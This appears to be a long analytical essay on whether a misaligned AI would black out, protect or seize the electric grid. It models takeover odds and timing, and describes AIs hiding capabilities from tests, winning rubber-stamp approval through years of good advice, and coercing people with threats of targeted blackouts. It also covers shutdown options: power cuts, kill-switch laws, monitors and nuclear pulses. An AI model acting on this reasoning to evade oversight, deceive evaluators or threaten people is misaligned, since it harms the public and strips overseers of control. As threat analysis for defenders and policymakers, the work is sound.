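A partial attack might not require the AI to disable opposition. If an AI blacked out a city for an hour while it did something else, people would restore the power and keep maintaining the grid. The main risk to the AI would be that people discovered it was responsible. The inequality is about takeover, so it mostly doesn't apply to small attacks like this, which an AI could find worthwhile much earlier.

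It also treats every outcome as total success or total failure. Carlsmith's best peaceful option may be worth a lot to an AI with modest goals. Suppose such an AI values complete control at 100, failure at zero and continuing to run as it does now at 50. Even the attack with robots would then be a bad choice, because a 36% chance of 100 is worth only 36. An AI that wanted as many resources as possible might value continuing as it is at 1. The 4% chance would then be worth taking if it had no better opportunity to wait for.

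The answer also depends on how far ahead the AI's goals extend. Carlsmith points out that an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes has no use for a takeover that takes longer. An AI that cared about nothing beyond next week would therefore have little reason to take over the world. But if a blackout helped it achieve something by next week, it would need its computers to last only until then, so the slow decay of power stations and chips wouldn't deter it.

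### Why not make a deal?

Bargaining is the largest omission. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard model of war from the study of international relations. Two sides fight over a fixed amount of resources, the fighting destroys part of them, and the winner takes the rest. If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the resources, each can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the original resources by fighting. Both would do better by agreeing on any split that gave each side more than 40%.

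The more a war would destroy, the more room there is for a deal. If wrecking the grid destroyed half of everything both sides wanted, fighting would be worth 25% of the original total to each, and both would prefer any split that gave each side between 25% and 75%. A comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* makes the general point that many social scientists think war is usually costlier and riskier than trade between rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate.

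Goldstein nevertheless thinks that war between people and AI systems is relatively likely, for several reasons. The two sides might disagree about who would win. If both were 70% sure of victory in a war that destroyed 20% of the resources, each would demand at least 56% of the resources to keep the peace, and no split could give both sides that much. Such disagreement is likely because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do, and because there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Each side might also doubt that the other would keep a deal after growing stronger. And if a war did start, they might find it hard to agree on limits such as sparing cities, since an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own that people could spare in return.

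His model is for AI systems with roughly human-level power. He doesn't think it would apply to systems far stronger than people, because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. But an AI that still needed people to run its power stations would lose a lot in a war even if its weapons were much better than theirs, so the model may remain useful for longer than he suggests.

Two AIs might settle their differences more easily than an AI and a government. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an AI could reveal private information by copying itself and letting the other side inspect the copy. AI systems may also be much better than people at making promises they can't break. But this ability could backfire if each AI committed to a demand before knowing what the other had committed to, and the demands were incompatible.

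### Reasons to wait

In most detailed takeover stories, the AI waits before acting openly. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading group's guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, summarises his scenario in four phases. First, researchers make an AI that helps to improve itself. Second, the AI becomes the main source of its own improvement. Third, it prepares covertly by making a robust long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping from human control. It acts openly only in the fourth phase.

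A large blackout would belong to that last phase. Before then, the AI would have good reason to keep the grid working, because a reliable supply helps it grow and every investigation of a suspicious outage could expose it. The useful preparations would be the ones that raise $r$ and $m$, such as private power stations and robots that can repair them. People are already building the power stations, and many companies are trying to build the robots, so the AI might only have to encourage them.

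AI 2027 goes much further, describing a robot economy that produces a million new robots a month by the end of 2028 and would double in size in about a year even without trading with people. In 2029 a few niche industries still sell things to the robots, while everyone else lives on a generous basic income or pretends to work. The scenario's AI, Consensus-1, waits unusually long by human standards before turning on people, because it cares about succeeding reliably and can still improve its odds. People also trust it more with each week that passes without treachery.

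By mid-2030 in this story, $s$, $r$ and $m$ would all be close to 1, but so would $w$. People could no longer stop the AI, whether or not it attacked them. The AI kills them because they are in the way of its factories, so the attack gains it land and time but barely raises its chance of success. An AI that waits long enough may therefore have no use for a blackout.

Waiting is less attractive if people might stop the AI in the meantime. If the AI waits $T$ years before attacking, if people have a chance $h$ of stopping it each year, and if the later attack would succeed with probability $p$, then

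$$w = p \, (1-h)^T$$

Suppose that the AI could attack now with a 4% chance of success, or wait for robots and attack with a 36% chance. If robots were five years away, it would do better to wait unless people had more than about a 36% chance of stopping it each year. That break-even risk falls to about 20% a year for a ten-year wait and about 4% for a fifty-year wait. The choice therefore depends heavily on when robots will be ready. On Cotra's forecast of five to ten years, the AI would usually do better to wait, but on Lee's forecast of fifty, even a modest yearly risk of being stopped could make attacking now the better choice.

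The same reasoning suggests that a patient AI would keep waiting only while another year improved its odds by enough to make up for the risk of being caught. With a 10% yearly risk, an improvement from 4% to 5% is enough, because 0.9 × 5% is 4.5%. Once the AI's odds passed 90%, no improvement could make up for that risk, since they can't rise above 100%. In AI 2027, the risk itself falls as trust grows, which is why Consensus-1 can be so cautious.

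In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that because a hostile AI might be immortal, it could spend years or decades gathering resources, knowledge and subtle influence, and so face little opposition when it acted. This would require the AI to stay in use, or at least in existence, for that long. Companies now usually replace their best models within a year or so. An AI could wait for decades only if it had escaped from its developers, made itself very hard to replace or ensured that its successors shared its goals.

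MIRI expects the wait to be much shorter. It thinks people will increasingly hand control of infrastructure to AI for economic reasons, and that a superintelligence could pay or manipulate them into helping it build its own infrastructure. As evidence that this could be fast, MIRI points to algae, which work like solar-powered factories and can double their numbers in less than a day. This shows that physics allows very fast growth, but not how long an AI would take to design something comparable that could also make chips or repair a transformer, which is what would determine $m$.

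### Reasons to strike early

The usual reason for an AI to attack early is that it could lose the opportunity by waiting. People might shut it down, retrain it to have different goals, or build a more capable system whose goals differ from its own.

Goldstein explains how this fear can lead to war when power is shifting. If one side is becoming stronger, the other may attack before it is too late, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The rising side may expect this and strike first. Sudden jumps in power are especially dangerous because they leave less time to renegotiate, and Goldstein expects AI capabilities to jump in this way.

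In his analysis AI is the rising side, so on average time should favor it. But a particular AI can be declining while AI as a whole is rising. The leading company's current model may be the most capable in the world this year and obsolete the next. If it expects its successor to have different goals, its chance of taking power may never be higher than it is now. In AI 2027, Agent-4 avoids this problem because its developers let it design the system that replaces it. An AI without that influence over its successors would have much more reason to hurry.

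The AI might also attack before it was self-sufficient. In the online debate mentioned earlier, another participant argued that an AI only has to be confident when it attacks that it will be able to make chips later. Refueling power stations could wait too. On this view, the AI would weigh the risk that people kill it, or launch another misaligned AI, against the risk that it can't build the rest of its infrastructure in time.

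The participant is right that $m$ depends on what the AI will be able to do by the time each part of its infrastructure fails. Chips last for years, so an AI could reasonably leave chip-making until later. But a large grid would probably fail within about a day if left unattended, so the AI would have to be able to balance it immediately. An AI that planned to develop the missing abilities after an attack would need its own power supply from the beginning, and enough robots or willing people to keep it running. It would also be relying on skills it had never used, which was AI Impacts' objection.

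An AI that overestimated $m$ could attack at the worst time for both sides. If it believed $m$ was 0.9 when the true value was 0.1, it would give up a 30% chance of success for a 4% chance.

### Does waiting also favor the defenders?

Delay gives people time to find out which AI systems are misaligned and correct them. Carlsmith thinks AI systems too weak to take over easily could be extremely useful for this. They could help with alignment research, methods for controlling other AI systems, cybersecurity, and possibly cooperation between countries.

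Some of the AI's preparations would also be visible, since robots and private power stations are large and people can count them. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI still depends on people for labor, chips and power, as well as how capable it is. In terms of the comparison, this would mean tracking $r$ and $m$ directly instead of guessing what an AI intends.

But a misaligned AI would use the same time to improve its position. Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), contrasts such an AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it.

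The AI might begin by hiding its abilities. Mohseni models a situation in which people would halt a highly capable AI if they knew how capable it was. The AI gains $V$ if it is allowed to continue, and tests detect concealment with probability $\eta$. If highly capable AIs are fairly rare, they all hide their abilities when hiding reduces their payoff by less than $(1-\eta)V$. This threshold is 40 if $V$ is 100 and tests detect concealment 60% of the time.

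In this model, aligned AIs also hide their capabilities if they value continuing to run, so catching an AI doing this doesn't show that it is misaligned. Mohseni concludes that people shouldn't decide whether to halt an AI based on capability alone, because such a rule gives every capable AI a reason to do badly on tests. This result depends on the AI wanting to keep running, and an AI that cared enough about human safety might prefer to be halted.

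People also have a reason to act while they still can. In another part of the model, they can halt the move to more capable and independent AI after the first of two periods. They do so if they expect the later agreement to leave them with less than they have now, even when a different agreement would have been better for both sides. A binding promise from the AI would solve this, but the AI might later outthink whoever enforced it. Mohseni therefore thinks people should try to build such commitments early, before they lose their leverage.

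Preparing to halt an AI lowers its $w$, which could provoke the early attack that people wanted to prevent. They could reduce this danger by not letting the AI learn that they had discovered it until they were ready to act. They could also offer it something better than deletion, such as storing the model and reconsidering its case later. If the AI believed the offer, and this raised $w$ from 0.02 to 0.1, an attack with a 4% chance of success would no longer make sense. It's not clear how people could make such an offer believable to an AI that knew they had good reasons to deceive it.

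For now, delay probably favors the defenders, because nearly all the work of keeping chips powered still requires people, and research on detecting misalignment doesn't have to wait for better robots. That advantage would shrink if companies automated power stations and repair work before anyone could tell whether their AI systems were trustworthy. Cotra has proposed counting how many people AI systems depend on, which would give some warning of this, but nobody has yet done a careful count.

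## Could people disable the AI by cutting its electricity?

People could probably disable an AI that ran in one known data center by cutting its electricity, but it might take days and there could be legal obstacles. If the AI had working copies in several countries, a local cut would stop only some of them. A cut wide enough to reach every copy would probably hurt people more than the AI.

### Disconnecting one data center

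Cutting the power is normally a last resort. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks six responses to an escaped AI in order of escalation. It covers only what American authorities could do within the United States.

| Response | Who would do it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor the AI | its developer, or the company using it | the AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
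| Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords | developer or cloud provider | it has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | developer | copies already run on other people's machines |
| Shut down the data center | the site's operator | the operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| Force others to cut its network links | internet carriers and exchanges | one missed link may be enough for the AI |
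| Disconnect the site from the grid | utility, grid operator or government | backup power keeps it running, or it has computers abroad |

The earlier responses are more precise because a developer can stop one model and leave the rest of the building running. A power cut also stops any bank or hospital records system that shares the site.

Detection matters most, since nobody will unplug an AI that seems to be behaving well. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI now has an automated monitor that alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. The staff must pause the agent unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's results are less reassuring. When it tested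 its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, the monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the case for a power cut with an agent that a mid-sized company has adapted for commercial cyber operations and runs on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the company false logs. The developer of the underlying model can't switch the agent off, because it licensed the model without keeping any control over the finished agent. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous AI because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilization were threatened.

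A capable AI could make all five of the earlier responses fail at once by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown, or by compromising the computers that would carry it out. Multiplying the five separate probabilities of failure would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that all five fail.

### Who could order a power cut?

A data center's operator can switch it off at any time, but may not want to. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it's hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. It adds that AI companies have seen their models plan to steal their own weights and found reasons to dismiss each incident.

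Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the operator refused, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. The realistic route would be a court order, which takes time.

Existing emergency powers over electricity are poorly suited to shutting down an AI. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order temporary connections, generation and deliveries of power. Congress wrote it to keep electricity flowing, so an order to cut off one customer would be a new use that the customer could challenge. Some local building codes let officials disconnect power to a building that is an immediate danger to life, but their drafters presumably had fires and faulty wiring in mind.

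Texas has come closer to letting its grid operator, ERCOT, switch off data centers. SB 6, a 2025 state law, covers customers that draw 75 MW or more. Those that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut them off during load shedding. As an emergency approaches, ERCOT can also direct large customers with enough backup generation to use it or reduce their demand.

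Both powers are for electricity shortages, and SB 6 doesn't give officials a general right to disconnect a customer they consider dangerous. A data center can also meet ERCOT's needs by switching from the grid to its own generators, which would keep any AI inside running. At 24 kW per copy, the 75 MW threshold would be enough to run about 3,000 copies, so an AI with a few hundred could operate well below it.

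Congress is considering a bill that would let the government order AI companies to shut down their systems. Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could order a company to stop or shut down its AI after certain incidents. These include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, and unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. The bill doesn't mention electricity. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and that the bill wouldn't give the government its own switch.

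The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and only operators that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The mid-sized company in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably earn too little for the bill to apply. The developer might earn enough, but it no longer controls the agent. The July breach of Hugging Face might not count either, because it began inside a structured test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

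In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use a kill-switch law immediately in a crisis. Colgan and colleagues also complain that current proposals address who should decide to stop an AI but cover how to stop it in little detail.

Governments can also restrict AI without touching its power supply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order keeps customers from using a model but doesn't stop the model from running at its developer's own site. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security to build chips that work only with a valid license. If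 officials could withdraw the license, the chips would stop working even if they were abroad or powered by diesel generators. But existing versions of this technology would need much better protection against tampering, and countries with advanced chips would have to agree to use it.

### What backup power does to the delay

Backup power can delay a shutdown by a day or more after the grid is disconnected. The campuses without diesel generators would stop almost at once, but an ordinary rented data center commonly has fuel for a day or two, and its operators can order more. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centers running after they lost grid power. A site that generates all its own electricity would keep running after a disconnection, so officials would have to shut off its gas supply instead.

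A day would be long enough to copy a large AI model to another site. A model with 500 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 500 gigabytes, or 4,000 gigabits. Copying it would take less than seven minutes over a link that carries 10 gigabits per second, and about 11 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. The copy would still need a suitable server to run on, but an AI with warning of a power cut would have a strong reason to look for one.

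Officials should therefore cut the network before the power, or at the same time. Colgan and colleagues argue more generally that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown.

Someone inside the building could avoid the delay. Many data centers have emergency switches, meant mainly to protect staff and firefighters, that disconnect the computers from the grid, batteries and generators. Police with a court order and a cooperative technician might therefore stop an AI faster than the utility could. They would also have to make sure the machines didn't restart automatically.

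To cut the AI's power, people would need to know which building it is running in. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the AI could be running at any of many sites that are smaller and less visible than the campus where it was trained. A utility would almost certainly notice a customer drawing 1 GW, but the electricity use of a single server that draws as much as eight homes would look like that of any other small business.

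### Using the grid as a safety lever

Ulrik Horn, writing as an expert in the electric grid with an interest in AI safety, argues in *Ulrik Horn's Shortform* that electricity regulation could solve part of this problem in advance. Horn says that electricity makes up about 25% of a data center's cost and that governments already regulate the grid heavily, so safety rules could take effect there sooner than through broad AI laws.

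The cost figure looks too high for an AI campus. A campus that draws 1 GW all year uses about 8.8 billion kWh, which costs around $530 million at 6 cents per kWh. The chips and buildings cost tens of billions. But the chips can't run without electricity, so the argument holds even if the figure is lower.

Supporters of this approach have developed it in more detail in online discussions. They point out that people can copy a model or smuggle chips, but can't easily hide or move a campus that needs hundreds of megawatts. They suggest several kinds of rule:

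- Before a large site connects, its owner would disclose what kinds of AI it will run, who can use them and what backup power it has. Independent auditors would check the answers.
- Sites that met safety conditions could get a faster connection or more reliable service.
- Operators would report major changes later, such as new chips, new customers or a much more capable model.
- Utilities and governments would agree in advance how to cut off a site in an emergency, and which essential services in the same building would need protection.
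- Similar rules would apply to private power plants, so that companies couldn't avoid them by leaving the grid.

Some power companies have treated computing differently from other uses of electricity. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has a special rate for cryptocurrency miners. It can require them to cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's state grid company cut off cryptocurrency miners when electricity was short, but neither case involved a customer that was trying to stay connected.

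Supporters also expect these rules to affect an AI's plans. An AI that had to deal with fuel deliveries, manual switches and site staff as well as software might have to prepare for months or years longer, which would give people more time to notice its preparations.

The paper lists several problems with using energy controls to restrain AI. Companies could move abroad, divide the work among smaller sites or describe it as ordinary cloud computing. Energy regulators know little about AI and may not want the job. A government could abuse the rules for surveillance or censorship, or to favor particular companies. An emergency cut could also disrupt hospitals and telephone networks, or destroy evidence of what the AI had done. The paper describes energy controls as one layer of defense among several, strongest where an AI needs a large, visible site and weakest where it can run on a few cheap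 machines.

Disclosure seems the most useful of these rules, because it costs little and every other response depends on it. The Robot Insurgency exercise that Smith and colleagues ran involved a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Officials facing such an attack would need to know which buildings the agents could be running in.

### When states sabotage each other's AI

A government might also want to cut the power to an AI project in another country. In 2025 several AI policy researchers described a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert sabotage. If those failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or on nearby power plants, and finally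 attack the data center physically.

Electricity is therefore one of several targets in this scheme, and not the first. The proposal also recommends keeping data centers away from cities so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Distance would protect people less if the attack were on the power supply, because a power plant beside a remote data center may also serve a town a hundred miles away.

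Cutting the power works best against a project that is still training its AI. Training a frontier model requires a large data center campus, and a few weeks without power would delay it. Once the model is finished, its owners can run it at many smaller sites, and a rival would have to find them all to shut it down. The researchers therefore propose combining deterrence with protecting model weights and tracking advanced chips, much as governments track the materials for nuclear weapons.

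### A nuclear pulse

The most extreme way to cut an AI's electricity would be to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers this as a last resort against an AI that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the US government. He wanted options that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and worldwide. He set aside cutting power to data centers because it is a local measure, and missile strikes on power stations because he thought they would be hard to carry out on a global scale.

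A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse. The first part of the pulse lasts a tiny fraction of a second and can reach 50,000 volts per meter at the ground. That puts 500 volts across a conductor one centimeter long, which could destroy small electronic parts connected to it. A slower part of the pulse acts on long transmission lines and could do catastrophic damage to the power grid.

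A detonation at a higher altitude reaches a larger area but with a weaker pulse. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce more than 75% of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometers. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States, which is about 8 million square kilometers, would take 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. The detonations would also have to be some time apart, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that the next one depends on.

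Vermeer says that the option would be viable only under four assumptions:

1. The pulse would damage enough of the equipment that the AI needs. This is highly uncertain, and the only real test would be to set off a pulse. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the field to about a tenth, and large data centers may be well shielded.
2. The United States would have enough suitable warheads, and missiles to deliver them. This might be true for a limited set of targets, such as one country's data centers, but is harder to assume for the whole world.
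3. The pulse would hurt the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than it hurt people's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers wouldn't respond with their own weapons. The attack would look exactly like a nuclear first strike unless they knew its purpose and believed it.

He considers it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. He thinks officials who knew where the AI was running would do better with something less destructive, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centers or a region.

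The first and third assumptions also work against each other. If buildings protect the computers but the transmission lines fail, the pulse amounts to a very long blackout. An AI with a shielded site and its own generators could get through that, but most people could not.

### Who loses more from a wide cut?

Vermeer's third condition applies to any deliberate blackout, whether or not nuclear weapons cause it. Cutting power across a wide area is worthwhile only if it hinders the AI more than it hinders the people fighting it.

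| Length of blackout | What people lose | What the AI loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | traffic signals, lifts, some home medical equipment | the campuses that have no diesel |
| Days | refrigerated food, most fuel pumps, water where pumps lack backup | most sites that rely on diesel deliveries |
| Weeks | reliable hospital care, medicines, food deliveries | nearly all large-scale computing, but not small sites with their own power |

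Even short blackouts kill people. Researchers estimated that New York City had about 90 more deaths than normal during the August 2003 blackout, which lasted little more than a day. A study for Puerto Rico's government estimated almost 3,000 extra deaths there in the six months after Hurricane Maria. The storm itself and the damage to roads and hospitals caused some of those deaths, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of losing power alone.

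The AI would mostly lose running copies, computing power and time. This could ruin a plan that depended on speed, or let rivals abroad overtake it. But its stored weights would survive, so unlike the people who died in the outage, it could be brought back if someone restored the machines.

A blackout is a worse trade for people if the AI has copies in other countries. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centers, and that a rogue AI would quickly copy itself to whatever servers it could reach. If an AI had ten equal sites, four of them outside the United States, a complete American blackout would cut grid power to everyone in the country and still leave the AI with 40% of its computing.

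Now suppose that governments cooperate and cut power to each of the ten sites separately, with a 90% chance of success at each. On average, they would stop nine, but the chance of stopping all ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Stopping nine would be a large gain because the AI would have only a tenth of its computing power while investigators looked for the last site. But an AI that could rebuild from one copy could still recover.

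To shut down the most capable AI models, people would need to find the servers that can run them, because phones and ordinary laptops can't. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point describes a harder task in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. She says that AI is on phones and laptops as well as in data centers, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down.

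A network shutdown might stop the copies from working together, but it has the same problem with borders. Vermeer counts more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 exchanges where networks meet, in addition to satellites and private links. He concludes that shutting down the internet would at best contain an AI, and that people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

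The defenders would have similar trouble in a blackout, because they need telephones, laboratories, transport and probably AI systems of their own to find the remaining copies. The AI could have prepared for the blackout, while most households and companies would not have. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A deliberate blackout could make sense only in the first kind, since in the second people would suffer the blackout and still not regain control.

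Vermeer also assumes an AI that can function without human maintainers. This is the hardest case for the defenders, because such an AI could repair its own sites while people were short of food. Today's AI systems rely on people for nearly all physical work, so a long blackout would eventually stop them, but only after the economy they depend on had broken down.

Utilities could disconnect the large data centers and leave everyone else connected, which would be much better than a general blackout. An attacker would find it hard to cut off so many selected customers without destabilizing the grid, but utilities already control the switches and could spread the disconnections over several hours while power stations reduced their output. Losing banking, communications and other cloud services would still be very expensive, and someone would have to go to the sites with backup power to shut it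 off. Even so, hospitals and water pumps would keep their electricity, and the AI would lose most of its computing power in that country.

Cutting the electricity would work best early, before the AI had moved to smaller sites or other countries. But at that stage officials would have the least evidence that anything was wrong, and a judge or a foreign government would be hardest to convince.

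## Would the AI protect the grid or take control of it?

A misaligned AI that depended on the public grid for power would usually have good reason to protect it, and even more reason to control it. People would benefit only partly, because the AI would be protecting the supply to its own computers, which wouldn't always keep homes supplied. It might also stop protecting the grid altogether once it expected people to shut it down.

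### Why almost any goal needs electricity

The case for protection rests on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, Omohundro gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone turns it off, so it will try to stay on. It will also seek more space, time, matter and usable energy, because these help with almost any goal.

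Nick Bostrom made this idea, now called instrumental convergence, an important part of his argument in *Superintelligence*. An AI has a reason to survive if surviving helps it achieve its goal, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

An AI whose plans take years and whose computers draw on the grid would want to prevent ordinary outages. *AI for the Grid*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in September 2025, describes weather models that already help utilities trim branches and send repair crews to the right places before a storm.

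An AI that depends on the grid would also have reason to stop others from attacking it. A rival AI with its own power plant, for example, might gain from a regional blackout that shut down the first AI's data centers. If the first AI found a weakness in the grid that a rival could exploit, it would have reason to warn the utility or fix the weakness itself. People would benefit from this even if their welfare played no part in the AI's goals.

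The AI would also want more electricity, preferably soon. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, a large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten. Because of these lead times, an AI that expected to need the power in 2035 would have to start lobbying for it now.

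The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the premise that an AI would try to survive and gather resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he uses decision theory to study an AI with randomly chosen desires. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but he doesn't think we should give better than even odds that it would promote its own survival or gather resources. Critics reply that his models leave out the actions that matter most, the ones that put an AI in a better position to pursue its goals later.

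For electricity, the disagreement may not matter much. Companies train their AI systems to finish increasingly long tasks rather than giving them random desires, and nearly all of these tasks need a computer that stays on. A working grid also leaves less to chance than a broken one. The argument is weaker for an AI that can achieve its goal within hours, or for one that expects its copies to carry on using electricity from another grid.

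### Whose electricity would it protect?

An AI that protects the grid for its data centers usually protects it for everyone else too, because the same power stations and lines serve them all. But in a shortage, the AI and the other customers would be competing for limited power.

Modeling by the Electric Power Research Institute, reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggests that data centers could use nearly 60% of Virginia's electricity by 2030. If they used 60% and a winter storm left the state 20% short, with no power available from other states, keeping the data centers fully supplied would cut everyone else's electricity by half. If the data centers took the whole cut instead, they would lose a third of their supply and nobody's heating would go off. An AI that controlled the switches and cared only about its computers would keep the data centers fully supplied.

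A brief shortage would be easier to settle. In August 2020, California's grid operator ordered utilities to cut off customers on two evenings during a heatwave, and nearly half a million people lost power. The first evening's order was for about 1,000 MW, roughly what one frontier AI campus draws. An AI that paused such a campus for a couple of hours could have prevented that evening's cuts with very little loss to itself, and might do so to stay popular. It would be much less willing to give up power in a shortage that lasted all winter.

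For an AI, protecting its power supply includes protecting it from people who might cut it off. Omohundro's chess robot would treat a storm, a burglar and its owner reaching for the plug as the same kind of threat. An AI that made the grid more robust might therefore also make a deliberate shutdown harder, for example by arguing for a second transmission line to its data center. The argument would be sensible, and many human engineers would make it too.

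### How much of the grid does AI run?

Evidence up to September 2025 suggests that AI runs very little of the grid directly. CSIS describes promising tools that are mostly still in pilot projects. In an International Energy Agency survey, 70% of grid operators said they used AI for planning and looking after equipment, and 54% for developing the grid. Only 23% used it in daily operations, such as forecasting demand.

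Operators are reluctant to rely on AI for critical decisions and prefer software that advises them. CSIS also recommends keeping people in charge of these decisions, partly because it is hard to check how an AI system reached its answer. But both CSIS and the White House want faster adoption, and the White House's AI Action Plan treats slow adoption as an obstacle to AI's economic benefits.

Researchers have worked for some years on AI assistants for grid control rooms. RTE, which runs France's transmission network, has held public competitions in which AI agents keep a simulated grid running. In a 2021 edition, the agents also had to warn a human operator when they expected to fail. This division of labor makes sense if the agent is honest, but a misaligned agent could choose when to warn the operator.

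Human approval may also become a formality. Suppose an operator approves 100 recommendations per shift and one in 10,000 is harmful. The operator will typically approve thousands of good recommendations before a harmful one appears, and would need unusual discipline to examine that one as carefully as the very first recommendation. An AI that wanted control could gain it by giving good advice for several years.

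The survey suggests that AI would first gain influence in grid planning. An AI that wanted more power plants could forecast slightly too much demand, and nobody could prove it wrong for years. Human forecasters have overestimated demand by honest mistake. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of utilities in the American northwest, expected demand to keep growing at about 7% a year and began building five nuclear plants, but finished only one. In 1983 it announced that it couldn't pay $2.25 billion of bonds, and some customers in the region are still paying for reactors that never produced any electricity. An AI that needed power would be much less concerned about building an unnecessary plant than the people who had to pay for it.

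AI could also gain influence through virtual power plants, which are groups of home batteries, electric cars, thermostats and factory machines that software manages together. The US Department of Energy thinks these could meet 10 to 20% of peak demand by 2030. CSIS argues that only recent AI has made it practical to coordinate so many small devices. If an AI ran such a system, it could deal with a shortage by turning down air conditioners in thousands of homes while its data centers stayed at full power. This would look like normal operation, and the customers would have agreed to it when they signed up.

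### Why break a grid you can direct?

An AI that could direct the grid would gain little by breaking it. A blackout would leave the AI with less electricity and prompt a search for whoever caused it. By controlling the grid instead, the AI could give its own sites priority, locate rivals' data centers by their electricity use, and influence where new power lines are built. It could also still cause a blackout later.

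An AI that controlled the grid through software could lose that control more easily than it might seem, though. Utility staff ended the 2015 blackout in Ukraine by driving to substations and working the equipment by hand, and operators who became suspicious of an AI could do the same. The AI would keep control for long only if people didn't notice, didn't object or no longer knew how to run the grid without it.

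A threat can be worth more to the AI than the blackout itself. Suppose that people expect a blackout to cost them $L$ and believe there is a probability $q$ that the AI will cause one if they refuse its demand. If they think only about this one decision, they should give up anything worth less than

$$q \times L$$

With $L$ at $10 billion and $q$ at 0.2, the AI could get a concession worth up to $2 billion without losing its own electricity. If it caused the blackout instead, it would get nothing directly and might lose its data centers.

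The AI's need for the grid is also why people might not believe the threat, since carrying it out would hurt the AI itself. The more it needs the grid, the lower $q$ should be, but two things could raise $q$ again.

The AI could make smaller threats, such as cutting power to one office district for an hour. This would do the AI almost no harm, so people would have little reason to think it was bluffing, and it could repeat the cut until they gave in. The approach works only if the AI can choose which small areas lose power. If it can only cause a huge blackout, its threat is much more frightening, but it is less likely to carry it out.

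The AI could also make its threat credible by changing its own goals. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, with pointing out that an AI might give itself a desire for retribution, even when retaliating would harm the AI itself, and then show the other side the change. The threat would be credible because the AI would prefer to carry it out. But people would need to be able to check the new goal, and at present they can't reliably read a model's goals. If they refused the AI's demands anyway, it would also be committed to blacking out its own computers.

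Any threat would also show people who had considered the AI a useful assistant that it was hostile. They might concede, then spend the next week sending crews to substations and removing its access. Open coercion therefore makes most sense for an AI that people already know is hostile, or one they can't remove quickly. If operators had forgotten how to balance the grid without the AI, it wouldn't need to make a threat, since everyone would already know what might happen if they turned it off.

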